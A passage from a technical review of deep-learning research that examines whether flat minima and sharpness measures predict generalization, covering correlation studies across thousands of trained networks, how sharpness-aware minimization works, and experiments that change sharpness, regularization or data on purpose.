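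Some of the conflict is only apparent, because a flat network can overfit even if the flattest ones don't. The negative result of Liang and colleagues covers every network below a curvature threshold, whereas Ding and colleagues consider only networks with the minimum curvature, and Vardhan and colleagues only those within a constant factor of it.

That doesn't resolve the conflict with Wen and colleagues, whose memorizing network is as flat as an interpolator can be. Vardhan and colleagues attribute the difference to the inputs. The memorizing construction requires every training input to be a corner of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the inputs. This holds for inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, but they say it is unlikely for d Gaussian inputs in d dimensions.

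But d random points in d dimensions are practically always all corners of their convex hull, just as three points in ordinary space form a triangle. The memorizing network therefore exists for Gaussian inputs too if biases are allowed, and when n = d it doesn't need them. Each example can be given a ReLU unit whose weights are at slightly more than a right angle to all the other examples, so that only this example activates it. This network can fit any labels and reaches the lowest possible trace. On a fresh input, however, about half of the units are active, and the prediction is far off.

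The results are consistent because they differ in whether the network is chosen before or after the data. Each theorem of Vardhan and colleagues holds with high probability for a single network, and the proofs treat its hidden weights as fixed before the examples are drawn, but a memorizing network's hidden weights depend on the examples. Vardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet extend their results to all the flattest interpolators at once, and the construction above shows that no such extension is possible for ReLU with n = d. Training also sets the hidden weights using the data, so their conclusion that the flattest interpolators always generalize is stronger than what they prove. The theorems of Ding and colleagues and the result of Wen and colleagues for networks without biases cover every flattest solution. In those cases, the hidden units can't isolate single examples.

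### What carries over to deep networks

The memorizing construction of Wen and colleagues works for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, as long as the first layer has biases. It requires every training input to be a corner of the inputs' convex hull, which is easy to satisfy in high dimensions. For example, 50,000 random Gaussian points with 3,072 coordinates, the same number and dimension as the CIFAR-10 training images, would almost certainly all be corners. Real images are more structured, so this would need checking, but a low trace alone probably can't guarantee that a deep network generalizes.

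Most of these theorems also use squared loss instead of cross-entropy. With one-dimensional inputs and squared loss, flat solutions can't overfit. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* shows that they can with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, which is the setting of the flat but overfitted networks mentioned earlier. Such a network can fit every noisy label with a score of size γ and have a top eigenvalue of at most order n²γ · e^(−γ), which is about 0.00000003 for 100 examples and γ = 30. With logistic loss, the guarantee against overfitting holds only in the range of inputs where the network remains uncertain, so flatness is least informative about confident predictions.

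In the matrix problems and the bias-free networks of Wen and colleagues, flat solutions generalize because flatness limits the size of the weights, measured in a way that rescaling doesn't change. In the shattered networks, flatness doesn't limit their size, and training with weight decay gives much better generalization. If the same is true of deep networks, sharpness should predict little about generalization once we account for a suitable norm of the weights.

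## Comparisons across many trained convolutional networks

Researchers can test the link between sharpness and generalization most directly by training many networks, measuring how sharp each one is, and checking whether the flatter ones have smaller generalization gaps. Early studies of this kind ranked sharpness among the best predictors of the gap. Later studies found that the result depends heavily on the choice of networks and the size of the weight perturbations.

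### From batch size to thousands of networks

Much of the current interest in flat minima goes back to Keskar and colleagues, who compared networks trained with small and large batches. The large-batch networks did worse on test data and converged to sharper minima. But batch size could have affected sharpness and test performance separately.

Jiang and colleagues ran a much broader test. They varied seven training settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer), with three values for each, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With repeats and a second dataset of photographed house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, since otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalization gap. They also left out data augmentation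 (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Networks trained with it generalized better but often couldn't reach the target loss, so any measure that reflected the training loss would have seemed to predict generalization.

Jiang and colleagues scored more than 40 measures. An ordinary Kendall correlation (τ) over all the networks can mislead, because a measure may score well by tracking a single setting. For example, a measure that depended only on the depth of a network and was otherwise random would score 0.362. To prevent this, they compared only networks that differed in a single setting. For the learning rate, there were 3⁶ = 729 groups of three networks that differed only in learning rate. They computed τ within each group and averaged over the groups. They did the same for the other six settings and averaged the seven results. The depth-only measure scores just 0.11 on this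 average.

To measure sharpness, they searched for the largest perturbation of the weights that kept the training error at or below 10%, which is smaller for sharper networks. The "original" measures in the table below divide the norm of the weights by the size of this perturbation, a ratio motivated by PAC-Bayes bounds. The "relative" measures use only the size of the perturbation, with each weight perturbed in proportion to its magnitude.

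| Setting that varies | Worst case, original | Average case, original | Worst case, relative | Average case, relative | Conventional ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.490 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | −0.359 | −0.076 | 0.148 | −0.215 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.716 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.505 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.816 | 0.546 | 0.824 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| Optimizer | 0.297 | 0.341 | 0.297 | 0.186 | −0.055 |
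| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.564 | 0.741 | 0.147 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.185 | −0.086 | 0.269 | 0.195 | 0.171 |
| Average of the seven | 0.398 | 0.360 | 0.516 | 0.315 | 0.588 |
| Ordinary τ, all networks | 0.400 | 0.293 | 0.484 | 0.365 | – |

The relative worst-case sharpness measure did best, with an average of 0.516. It predicted the gap about as well as the true gap with random noise of about 2 percentage points added, which Jiang and colleagues scored for comparison and which averaged 0.487. Most other kinds of measure did worse. The path norm, which adds up products of weights along routes through the network, averaged 0.311. The number of parameters averaged −0.154, and a well-known bound based on the largest singular values of the layers averaged −0.434, so both tended to be lower when the gap was larger.

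The last column shows how well conventional wisdom about each setting predicted the gap, such as the belief that larger learning rates and smaller batches help. A score that added up these conventional rankings would average 0.588, more than any of the sharpness measures. Sharpness still has the advantage that one can compute it without knowing how the network was trained, and it detected differences between optimizers that the conventional rankings missed. But for most settings, it predicted the gap no better than the setting itself did. For dropout it did far worse, and three of the four measures had the wrong sign.

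### Judging a measure by its worst cases

A measure with a good average score can still fail in ways that matter for a theory. Suppose a measure always ranks two networks correctly for nine out of ten changes to the training settings, and always incorrectly for the tenth. It is wrong in only 10% of comparisons, so τ = 0.8. But if the tenth change is adding a fifth layer, the measure doesn't explain that layer's effect at all.

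Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore judge each measure by its worst case. They take two combinations of settings that differ in one respect and train ten networks with each, using different random seeds. Pairing each network from one combination with each from the other gives 100 comparisons. The sign-error is the share of these comparisons in which the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalization gap, with more weight on comparisons where the gaps differ more. A measure's score is its largest sign-error over all such pairs of combinations.

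"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and the Street View House Numbers dataset, varying the learning rate, depth, width and amount of training data. It judged each measure by its worst error rate, across pairs of these settings, in predicting which setting would generalize better. None did better than a coin flip by this standard, because every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair.

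This is a demanding test, since one failure among hundreds of pairs is enough to give a measure the worst possible score. The breakdown by setting is more informative:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data.
- For the learning rate, measures based on norms did better than the others, including sharpness.
- Changes in depth defeated most measures. A PAC-Bayes measure of flatness that scales the noise to the weights did relatively well. It predicted the effect of increasing the depth from 3 to 4, but failed completely from 4 to 5.
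- Changes in width barely affected the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 pairs showed a difference larger than the sampling noise.

Dziugaite and colleagues excluded pairs whose gaps differed by less than the noise. Jiang and colleagues kept them, which is probably part of why the scores for width in the table above are low. Even the imaginary measure with 2 points of noise scored only 0.360 there, so a good measure could not have scored much higher.

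The average results of the two studies also differ. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip on average. In the earlier study, the relative worst-case measure scored 0.824 for depth, which means it ordered about 91% of pairs correctly. The networks differed in several ways, including dropout, which most networks in the earlier study used and none in the later one did. A measure's high score on one collection of networks may therefore not carry over to another, even when both contain small convolutional networks trained on the same images.

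### How pooling groups can reverse a trend

Andriushchenko and colleagues included data augmentation, which Jiang and colleagues had left out. They trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the strength of SAM, data augmentation and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They had already found only weak correlations between sharpness and generalization in larger models, and wanted to know whether the transformer architecture, the size of the datasets or incomplete training was the cause. To rule out incomplete training, they kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%, so the test error is nearly the same as the gap between training and test error.

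Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, adaptive worst-case sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was weaker, at 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the logits were normalized.

An invented example shows how this can happen.

| Group | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1, 2, 3 | 7%, 8%, 9% |
| Augmentation | 4, 5, 6 | 3%, 4%, 5% |

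Within each group, flatter networks always do better, so τ = 1. Pooling the groups gives 15 pairs of networks. The 6 pairs within groups agree with the rule, but all 9 pairs across groups contradict it, so τ = (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. If the augmented networks had sharpness values of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, three of the cross-group pairs would agree and τ would be 0.2. If they were flatter than all the others, τ would be 1. The pooled correlation depends on how far apart the groups lie, even though the relationship within each group never changes. This effect gets stronger with more groups because a smaller share of the pairs lies within a group, only about a quarter for four groups of equal size.

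Augmentation can shift the measured sharpness of a whole group of networks for reasons unrelated to any benefit of flatness. Andriushchenko and colleagues always measured sharpness on the original images, but some of the networks had trained on altered or blended ones, so those networks had minimized a different loss from the one used to measure their sharpness. Mixup also discourages confident predictions, and confidence affects the curvature of the cross-entropy. The change of sign with logit normalization suggests that differences in confidence partly explain the shift here.

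Someone choosing between learning rates with a fixed augmentation recipe can use the correlation within a group. But a general explanation of why some networks generalize better than others should also cover the effect of augmentation, one of the most reliable ways to improve an image classifier, and sharpness did not explain that effect in this experiment.

The results for vision transformers were less favorable to the flatness hypothesis. Sharpness and test error had no strong positive correlation even within groups, and without logit normalization the correlation was −0.68. Many transformers had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness. The flattest networks weren't consistently the best, which counts against even the weak hypothesis. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried twelve definitions of sharpness at several radii and reached similar conclusions.

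In both architectures, networks trained with larger learning rates were flatter, especially within a group. For ResNets trained from scratch, larger learning rates also tend to improve test error, so sharpness looks like a good predictor. In other settings, such as fine-tuning, a large learning rate can raise test error, so flatter networks can generalize worse.

Earlier studies that varied several hyperparameters may provide less independent evidence than they appear to. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size, momentum and, in normalized networks, weight decay all affect the amount of noise in SGD, as the learning rate does. A study that varies all four may therefore mostly repeat one test of sharpness instead of running four separate ones.

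### Rényi sharpness and the choice of order

Zhang and colleagues' Rényi sharpness, which measures how unevenly curvature is spread over directions, seems to do much better. They trained ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ResNets on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. They report that Rényi sharpness correlated strongly with the gap in loss in every setting, and more strongly than the trace, adaptive sharpness or a PAC-Bayes measure did.

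However, Rényi sharpness has an adjustable order α, and Zhang and colleagues plot the value of α that gives the highest correlation. They also compute the measure separately for every layer and for the whole network, which gives more versions to choose from. Some of these will fit well by luck. The competing measures had some of the same advantage, since Zhang and colleagues searched thirteen radii for ordinary and adaptive sharpness.

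If a measure is unrelated to the generalization gap, its τ across 30 networks has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of 20 such independent measures would typically reach about 0.24 by chance. Choosing the best measure could therefore make a weak correlation look moderate, but it is unlikely to produce a very strong one by itself.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing α from the eigenvalues of the Hessian. If the eigenvalues that matter form several separate clusters, α should be below 1. If there is a single cluster of large eigenvalues, α should be above 1. The best-fitting α was on the predicted side of 1 in 1,451 of 1,630 cases (89%), which suggests that the best value isn't just noise. But the rule doesn't predict the value itself, and the same experiments helped to motivate it. A better test would fix α and the layer in advance and then use new networks.

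The choice of networks matters more. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the optimizer and the weight decay, so their experiments resemble the within-group comparisons, in which adaptive sharpness also did well for ResNets. The experiments don't test whether Rényi sharpness can explain the differences between networks trained with and without augmentation or mixup.

### Sharpness paired with complexity

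PAC-Bayes bounds include both sharpness and a measure of complexity, and Cheng and colleagues ask whether the two predict generalization better together than separately. Jiang and colleagues had combined them into single scores with a fixed formula. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the formula loses information, so they don't use one.

Their test uses only pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. If the two-factor view is right, the network that is lower on both should also have the smaller gap. The contradiction rate is the share of these pairs for which this prediction is wrong, so random guessing would give a rate of 50%. Suppose four networks have the following values.

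| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.40 |

Sharpness alone predicts one of the six pairs incorrectly, because B is flatter than C but has a larger gap. When both factors are used, the test excludes C's pairs with A and B because C has the lowest complexity. The remaining four predictions are correct, so the contradiction rate is zero.

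Cheng and colleagues trained 48 to 60 networks for each combination of architecture, dataset and optimizer, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept only the networks whose training loss was at most 0.01, which left 24 to 58 per combination. They combined four measures of sharpness, all scaled to the size of the weights, with four measures of complexity.

The radius at which they measured sharpness made the largest difference. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalization (a step that standardizes each unit's output over a batch), they paired the trace with the norm of the weights. The contradiction rate was 49.5%, no better than guessing, when they computed the trace from second derivatives, and 3.4% when they instead used the average loss increase under large perturbations.

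The table below shows the share of network pairs that each measure orders wrongly. The three middle columns cover all pairs, while the last column covers only those on which sharpness and complexity agree. Complexity here means the function norm, explained below. The two vision transformers were trained with AdamW, and the other networks with SGD.

| Network | Trace, tiny radius | Trace, large radius | Function norm | Large-radius trace with function norm |
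|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 3.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet without batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
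| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Vision transformer without layer normalization, CIFAR-100 | 39.4% | 32.0% | 17.2% | 12.8% |

Curvature in the strict sense, measured by the trace at a tiny radius, predicted generalization worse than chance in six of the eight rows. Sharpness at the large radius predicted it well on its own for most of the networks. This result is the strongest evidence for sharpness from the newer studies, and it doesn't depend on the pairing.

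But at the large radius, each weight receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half its own size, which is far too much for second derivatives to describe the resulting loss. A network's ability to withstand large perturbations to all its weights at once predicts its generalization gap. This is a kind of robustness, but it is quite different from the original idea of a test surface shifted slightly sideways.

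The very low contradiction rates also need careful interpretation, because the test skips pairs on which the two factors disagree. For VGG13, the error rates in the table imply that sharpness and the function norm agree on only about 58% of pairs, and the two-factor view makes no prediction for the other 42%. The 2.8% contradiction rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 21.2% for sharpness alone, which covers every pair. Linear regression gives a fairer comparison and shows that complexity did add information for VGG13. Sharpness alone explained 82% of the variance in the gap, the function norm alone explained 30%, and the two together explained 97%.

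The function norm measures a network's complexity from its outputs instead of its weights. Cheng and colleagues run a fixed set of images through the network, subtract the average logit from the logits for each image, and measure the overall size of the result. Changes to the network that leave its predictions unchanged do not affect this norm. It was the most stable measure of complexity when they pooled networks from different sources. With networks from four architectures on CIFAR-10, pairing large-radius sharpness with the function norm gave a contradiction rate of 2.1%, compared with 29.9% for the norm of the weights. With six architectures across both datasets, the rates were 2.7% and 30.7%.

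This stability may simply be due to confidence. The function norm grows with the size of the logits, which mostly reflects confidence in a well-trained classifier, and Cheng and colleagues predict the gap in cross-entropy, which also depends on the size of the logits. Suppose a network fits its training images almost perfectly but misclassifies 8% of test images, and on those images the correct class's logit is 5 below the highest. The test loss is then about 0.08 · 5 = 0.4. Doubling all the logits doubles both the function norm and the gap, but the error rate stays the same. Confident networks also suffer a larger increase in loss when noise destroys their predictions, so large-radius sharpness may partly measure confidence too. This is a legitimate way to predict the gap in loss, but the same measures may not predict error rates equally well.

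Pooling across architectures is also a different test from pooling across augmentation settings. Cheng and colleagues did not vary augmentation or mixup, so their success in pooled settings doesn't resolve the problem that Andriushchenko and colleagues found.

WideResNet without batch normalization is the clearest failure. The contradiction rate was 31.3% for large-radius sharpness with the function norm, and 27.7% for the best of the sixteen combinations. The function norm alone was wrong for 29.1% of all pairs, so adding sharpness hardly helped. Sharpness alone ordered 94% of WideResNet pairs correctly with batch normalization but only 54% without it. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would fix this or some further factor is missing. One would not have known in advance that removing batch normalization would be harmless for ResNet-18 and VGG13 but not for WideResNet.

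### Corrupted test images

If small changes to the loss surface have little effect on flat networks, degraded images might also affect them less. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues tested this in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), using three convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on corrupted or perturbed test images.

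Many sharpness measures correlated positively with the generalization gap on corrupted images as well as with the ordinary gap. This mildly supports flatness, but part of the correlation reflects ordinary generalization, since the gap to corrupted images includes the gap to clean ones. When Nakai and colleagues instead predicted the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted test images, the correlations were generally weaker. Andriushchenko and colleagues had also found a weaker trend for corrupted images than for clean ones.

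The correlations again depended on which setting varied. For one of the architectures, many measures were close to chance or worse when only the learning rate changed, but several sharpness measures did much better when only the weight decay changed. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the learning rate had been one of the settings for which sharpness correlated best with generalization. The two studies used different test images, and the newer one stopped training after a fixed number of passes through the data, while the older one stopped at a fixed loss.

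Nakai and colleagues also tested whether sharpness is useful for choosing a network. They used a measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets of trained networks, then scored the choice from 0 (the smallest generalization gap in the set) to 1 (the largest).

| Method of choosing | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss increase under noise × distance from initial weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
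| Worst-case sharpness, estimated with one gradient step | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

The best sharpness measure multiplies the effect of noise by how far the weights moved during training, much as PAC-Bayes bounds combine sharpness with distance. Both sharpness measures clearly beat a random choice. Their advantage over held-out accuracy is small compared with the uncertainty, and the 26 sets share architectures and trained networks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The comparison included only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01, a cutoff that Nakai and colleagues did not set in advance. A network can also have a smaller gap despite lower accuracy on both training and corrupted images.

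### What these comparisons cannot show about cause

None of these studies changes sharpness directly, so a training setting could be affecting both sharpness and the generalization gap. Comparing networks that differ in only one setting removes the influence of the other settings, but not of the one that varies. The learning rate is an obvious candidate, because gradient descent with large steps can't settle in sharp regions, whether or not flatness improves generalization. If large learning rates also improved generalization by some unrelated mechanism, sharpness could get a perfect score for that setting without having any effect on generalization.

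Jiang and colleagues tried to go beyond correlation with a test of conditional independence. They measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper reduces the uncertainty about which has the larger generalization gap, when up to two of the training settings are already known. A measure's score is the smallest reduction across the choices of settings. The relative worst-case measure scored highest, at 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly as informative as a predictor that is right 64% of the time.

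If the score is above zero, one or two settings cannot explain the whole correlation. But at least five settings remain free to vary, and several of them may act through the same noise in SGD. This design cannot fix all seven, because that would leave nothing to compare. The test also assumes that the training settings affect the gap only through some measurable property of the trained network. Even if that is true, sharpness could be a by-product of the property that matters.

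Dziugaite and colleagues give an example of a measure that can predict error only because of how the training algorithm chooses the weights. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights that still separate the training examples by a fixed margin. Small weights then mean that the two classes lie far apart relative to the spread of the data, and a valid bound on the error rate grows with the norm of the weights. The norm could therefore be an excellent predictor across datasets. But the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, so multiplying all of them by ten after training changes the norm without changing the error rate. Sharpness could likewise be informative about deep networks only because of how they are trained, and training more networks by the usual methods would not show whether this is so.

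## Experiments that change sharpness, regularization or data on purpose

Rescaling the layers of a trained ReLU network is the simplest way to change its raw sharpness on purpose, and it leaves the generalization gap exactly the same. But people who favour flat minima usually claim that training a network to reach a flatter minimum will make it generalize better. This claim is harder to test, because any change to training also changes the function the network learns.

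### How sharpness-aware minimization works

The best-known method for making networks flatter is SAM, which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020. It tries to minimize the largest loss within a distance ρ of the weights. Searching for the exact maximum at every step would take far too long, so SAM estimates it from a single gradient:

1. Pick a batch and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current weights w.
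2. Move a distance ρ straight uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖. If the loss surface were a plane, this would be the worst point within that distance.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at the uphill point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary descent step with the gradient from the uphill point: w ← w − η∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖).

Every update needs two gradients instead of one, so SAM takes about twice as much computation per step as SGD.

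For small ρ, the gradient at the uphill point is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, which is the gradient of L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖. SAM therefore roughly adds a penalty on the length of the gradient. This penalty is zero at any exact minimum, flat or sharp, but it still affects training because the weights keep moving around the minimum, and the gradients there are longer when the minimum is sharp.

The two-weight model f(x) = abx, with loss ½(ab − 1)², shows how SAM moves towards flatter minima. At (2, 0.55) the gradient is (0.055, 0.2). With ρ = 0.05, SAM first moves uphill to about (2.013, 0.598), where the gradient is (0.122, 0.411), and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Ordinary gradient descent lowers a by 0.275 for each unit by which it lowers b, while SAM lowers a by 0.297. Over many steps, this small difference moves SAM along the curve of minima, ab = 1, towards (1, 1), where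 the trace of the Hessian is 2, compared with 4.25 at (2, 0.5). Gradient descent with small steps stays at the point where it reaches the curve.

### Accuracy gains

SAM reliably improves image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues compared it with SGD on several networks, averaging the test accuracy over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | SGD | SAM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 92.68% | 93.44% | 0.76 |
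| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 94.24% | 94.96% | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.36% | 96.95% | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 69.12% | 70.53% | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 72.60% | 74.86% | 2.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.47% | 83.55% | 2.08 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-50 | 59.62% | 60.70% | 1.08 |

For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, SAM made about 11% fewer errors than SGD. The gain on TinyImageNet is smaller than the standard error of the SGD result (1.51 points), so it could be noise. Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of passes over the data, so SAM seems to have used about twice as much computation as SGD.

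The comparison also included variants of SAM that target different kinds of sharpness. Eigen-SAM estimates the direction in which the loss surface curves most and adjusts the perturbation to control the top eigenvalue better. On CIFAR-100 it did no better than ordinary SAM, scoring 70.51%, 74.80% and 82.81% on the three networks. This is mild evidence that SAM's gains don't come from lowering the top eigenvalue, though Eigen-SAM may not have ended training with a lower eigenvalue than SAM.

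Zhang and colleagues' own variant, which penalizes Rényi sharpness, reached 83.67% on the WideResNet, against 83.55% for SAM. But it approximates the Hessian using the gradient, and for orders α above 1 it moves uphill along the gradient, like SAM. It differs from SAM mainly in how far it moves, so its success is weak evidence that the unevenness of the curvature matters.

### A useful penalty and a good predictor

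SAM changes every step of training, so it could improve accuracy for reasons other than flatness. The solvable models of Wen and colleagues and of Schliserman and colleagues suggest that low sharpness can't fully explain the solutions SAM finds.

Cheng and colleagues separate two questions: whether penalizing a quantity during training gives a better network in a particular setting, and whether lower values of that quantity go with better generalization across many trained networks. In their example, weight decay, penalizing the squared weights often improves test performance, but the squared norm can be an unreliable way to compare trained networks because rescaling changes it.

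Cheng and colleagues expect a quantity that predicts generalization across many networks to be a promising penalty too. That seems reasonable, but training can reduce sharpness without improving generalization. It can rebalance the layers, or it can enlarge the logits until the cross-entropy is nearly flat, which only makes the classifier more confident. Penalizing a good predictor might encourage such changes and destroy its correlation with generalization.

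### Lowering the top eigenvalue without better generalization

If low curvature explained SAM's gains, other ways of lowering curvature should help too, and SAM should keep helping wherever it lowers curvature. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested this for the top eigenvalue, λ_max. Most of their experiments used VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. They stopped each run at 99% training accuracy, so all the networks fitted the data about equally well.

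| Change to training | λ_max | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Larger learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Larger learning rate and batch size, in proportion | Falls | About the same |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Larger SAM radius, batches of 5,000 | Falls | No better, sometimes worse |
| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
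| Adding batch normalization | Little change | Better at large learning rates, worse at small ones |

With batches of 100, the results are consistent with the usual claim that flatter minima generalize better, but with batches of 5,000 that relationship disappears. Training with such large batches is close to full gradient descent, which tends to stay where λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, is about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A learning rate of 0.05 therefore gives a λ_max of about 40, largely regardless of what the network has learned.

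Kaur and colleagues found large-batch and small-batch networks with similar values of λ_max, but the small-batch networks were much more accurate. This counts against the view that flatness helps only once λ_max is low enough.

Some rows of the table are stronger evidence against flatness than others. The dropout experiment used a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Dropout helped up to a probability of about 0.2, and beyond that accuracy dropped while λ_max kept falling. But a dropout probability of 0.7 switches off most of the hidden units at each step, and the harm from that could easily outweigh any benefit from flatness. The SAM result is stronger evidence because the same algorithm lowered the same eigenvalue at both batch sizes but improved accuracy at only one of them.

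Even that result has an exception. When Kaur and colleagues added batch normalization to VGG-11, SAM improved accuracy with large batches too, although they ran each of those settings only once. They also warn that their findings may not hold for other measures of sharpness, such as the trace of the Hessian. Because λ_max is not corrected for the scale of the weights, some of the changes they measured may reflect changes in that scale.

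### Regularized networks at sharper minima

Regularization can also improve generalization while making a network sharper. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) found this with DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. The regularized networks generalized better than the unregularized ones but tended to have a larger top eigenvalue of the Hessian. Larger batches also raised this eigenvalue, as Keskar and colleagues had claimed.

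Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this more broadly, with ResNet-18, VGG-19 and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For each setting they trained ten networks without regularization. They then repeated the runs with weight decay, augmentation (random rotations and crops) or SAM, using the same initial weights and the same order of data. They measured sharpness in three ways:

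- relative flatness, computed at the last layer, where a higher value means a sharper network;
- the Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on how fast the loss on each example changes when all the weights grow or shrink together;
- the average change in loss at 100 slightly perturbed settings of the weights.

These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Test accuracy | Gap in accuracy (points) | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
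|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0% | 28.1 | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The most accurate networks were more than a hundred times as sharp as the least accurate ones. SAM alone raised accuracy and all three sharpness measures in each of the ten matched pairs. Weight decay alone made the networks sharper without a significant gain in accuracy. The pattern was less consistent on TinyImageNet, where Mason-Williams and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-18. There, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% but lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43.

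Differences in confidence probably explain much of the increase in sharpness, since a more confident classifier looks flatter under cross-entropy. The unregularized networks reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss of about 0.0001. The augmented networks reached about 99% training accuracy on the original images, or 98% with SAM, and were much less overconfident on the test set.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also varied the SAM radius, and their results fit this explanation. The training accuracy below is the test accuracy plus the gap.

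| SAM radius ρ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| 0.25 | 93.3% | 83.5% | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 64.5% | 62.9% | 4,156 |

Relative flatness stayed below 100 as long as the networks fitted all their training data, and jumped to several thousand once they no longer did. At the smallest radius, SAM made the network flatter and slightly more accurate. At the largest radius, the gap was the smallest in the table, at 1.6 points, but the network was the least accurate because it had barely fitted the training set.

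The stopping rule may also explain why Kaur and colleagues found that SAM lowers sharpness while Mason-Williams and colleagues often found the opposite. Kaur and colleagues stopped at a fixed training accuracy, but Mason-Williams and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, which left some SAM networks much less well fitted than others. The two studies also used different measures. The matched runs are good evidence that common sharpness measures can rise when regularization improves a network, but weaker evidence that the regularized networks would still be sharper if all the networks were equally confident.

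Mason-Williams and colleagues explain the pattern differently. They argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, including how closely its decision boundary has to pass between the classes. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two concentric rings of points, varying the gap between the rings. All the networks classified every test point correctly, but those trained on closer rings were sharper, so the difference in sharpness came from the task and not from overfitting. The experiment doesn't show that augmentation makes image classifiers sharper for the same reason, and they say that the causal relationship remains unresolved.

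### More data and wrong labels

Fan and colleagues changed the data instead of the training method. They trained networks on fractions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 ranging from 0.1% to 100%. They then compared the solutions on the loss surface of a small training set, where every solution had low loss.

They measure flatness as the volume of the basin around a solution, the region of weights where the training loss stays below 0.1. To estimate this volume, they move away from the solution in 500 random directions, record the distance r at which the loss crosses 0.1 in each direction, and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. They scale each perturbation to the size of the weights in the corresponding filter or layer to reduce the effect of rescaling.

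| Network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% |
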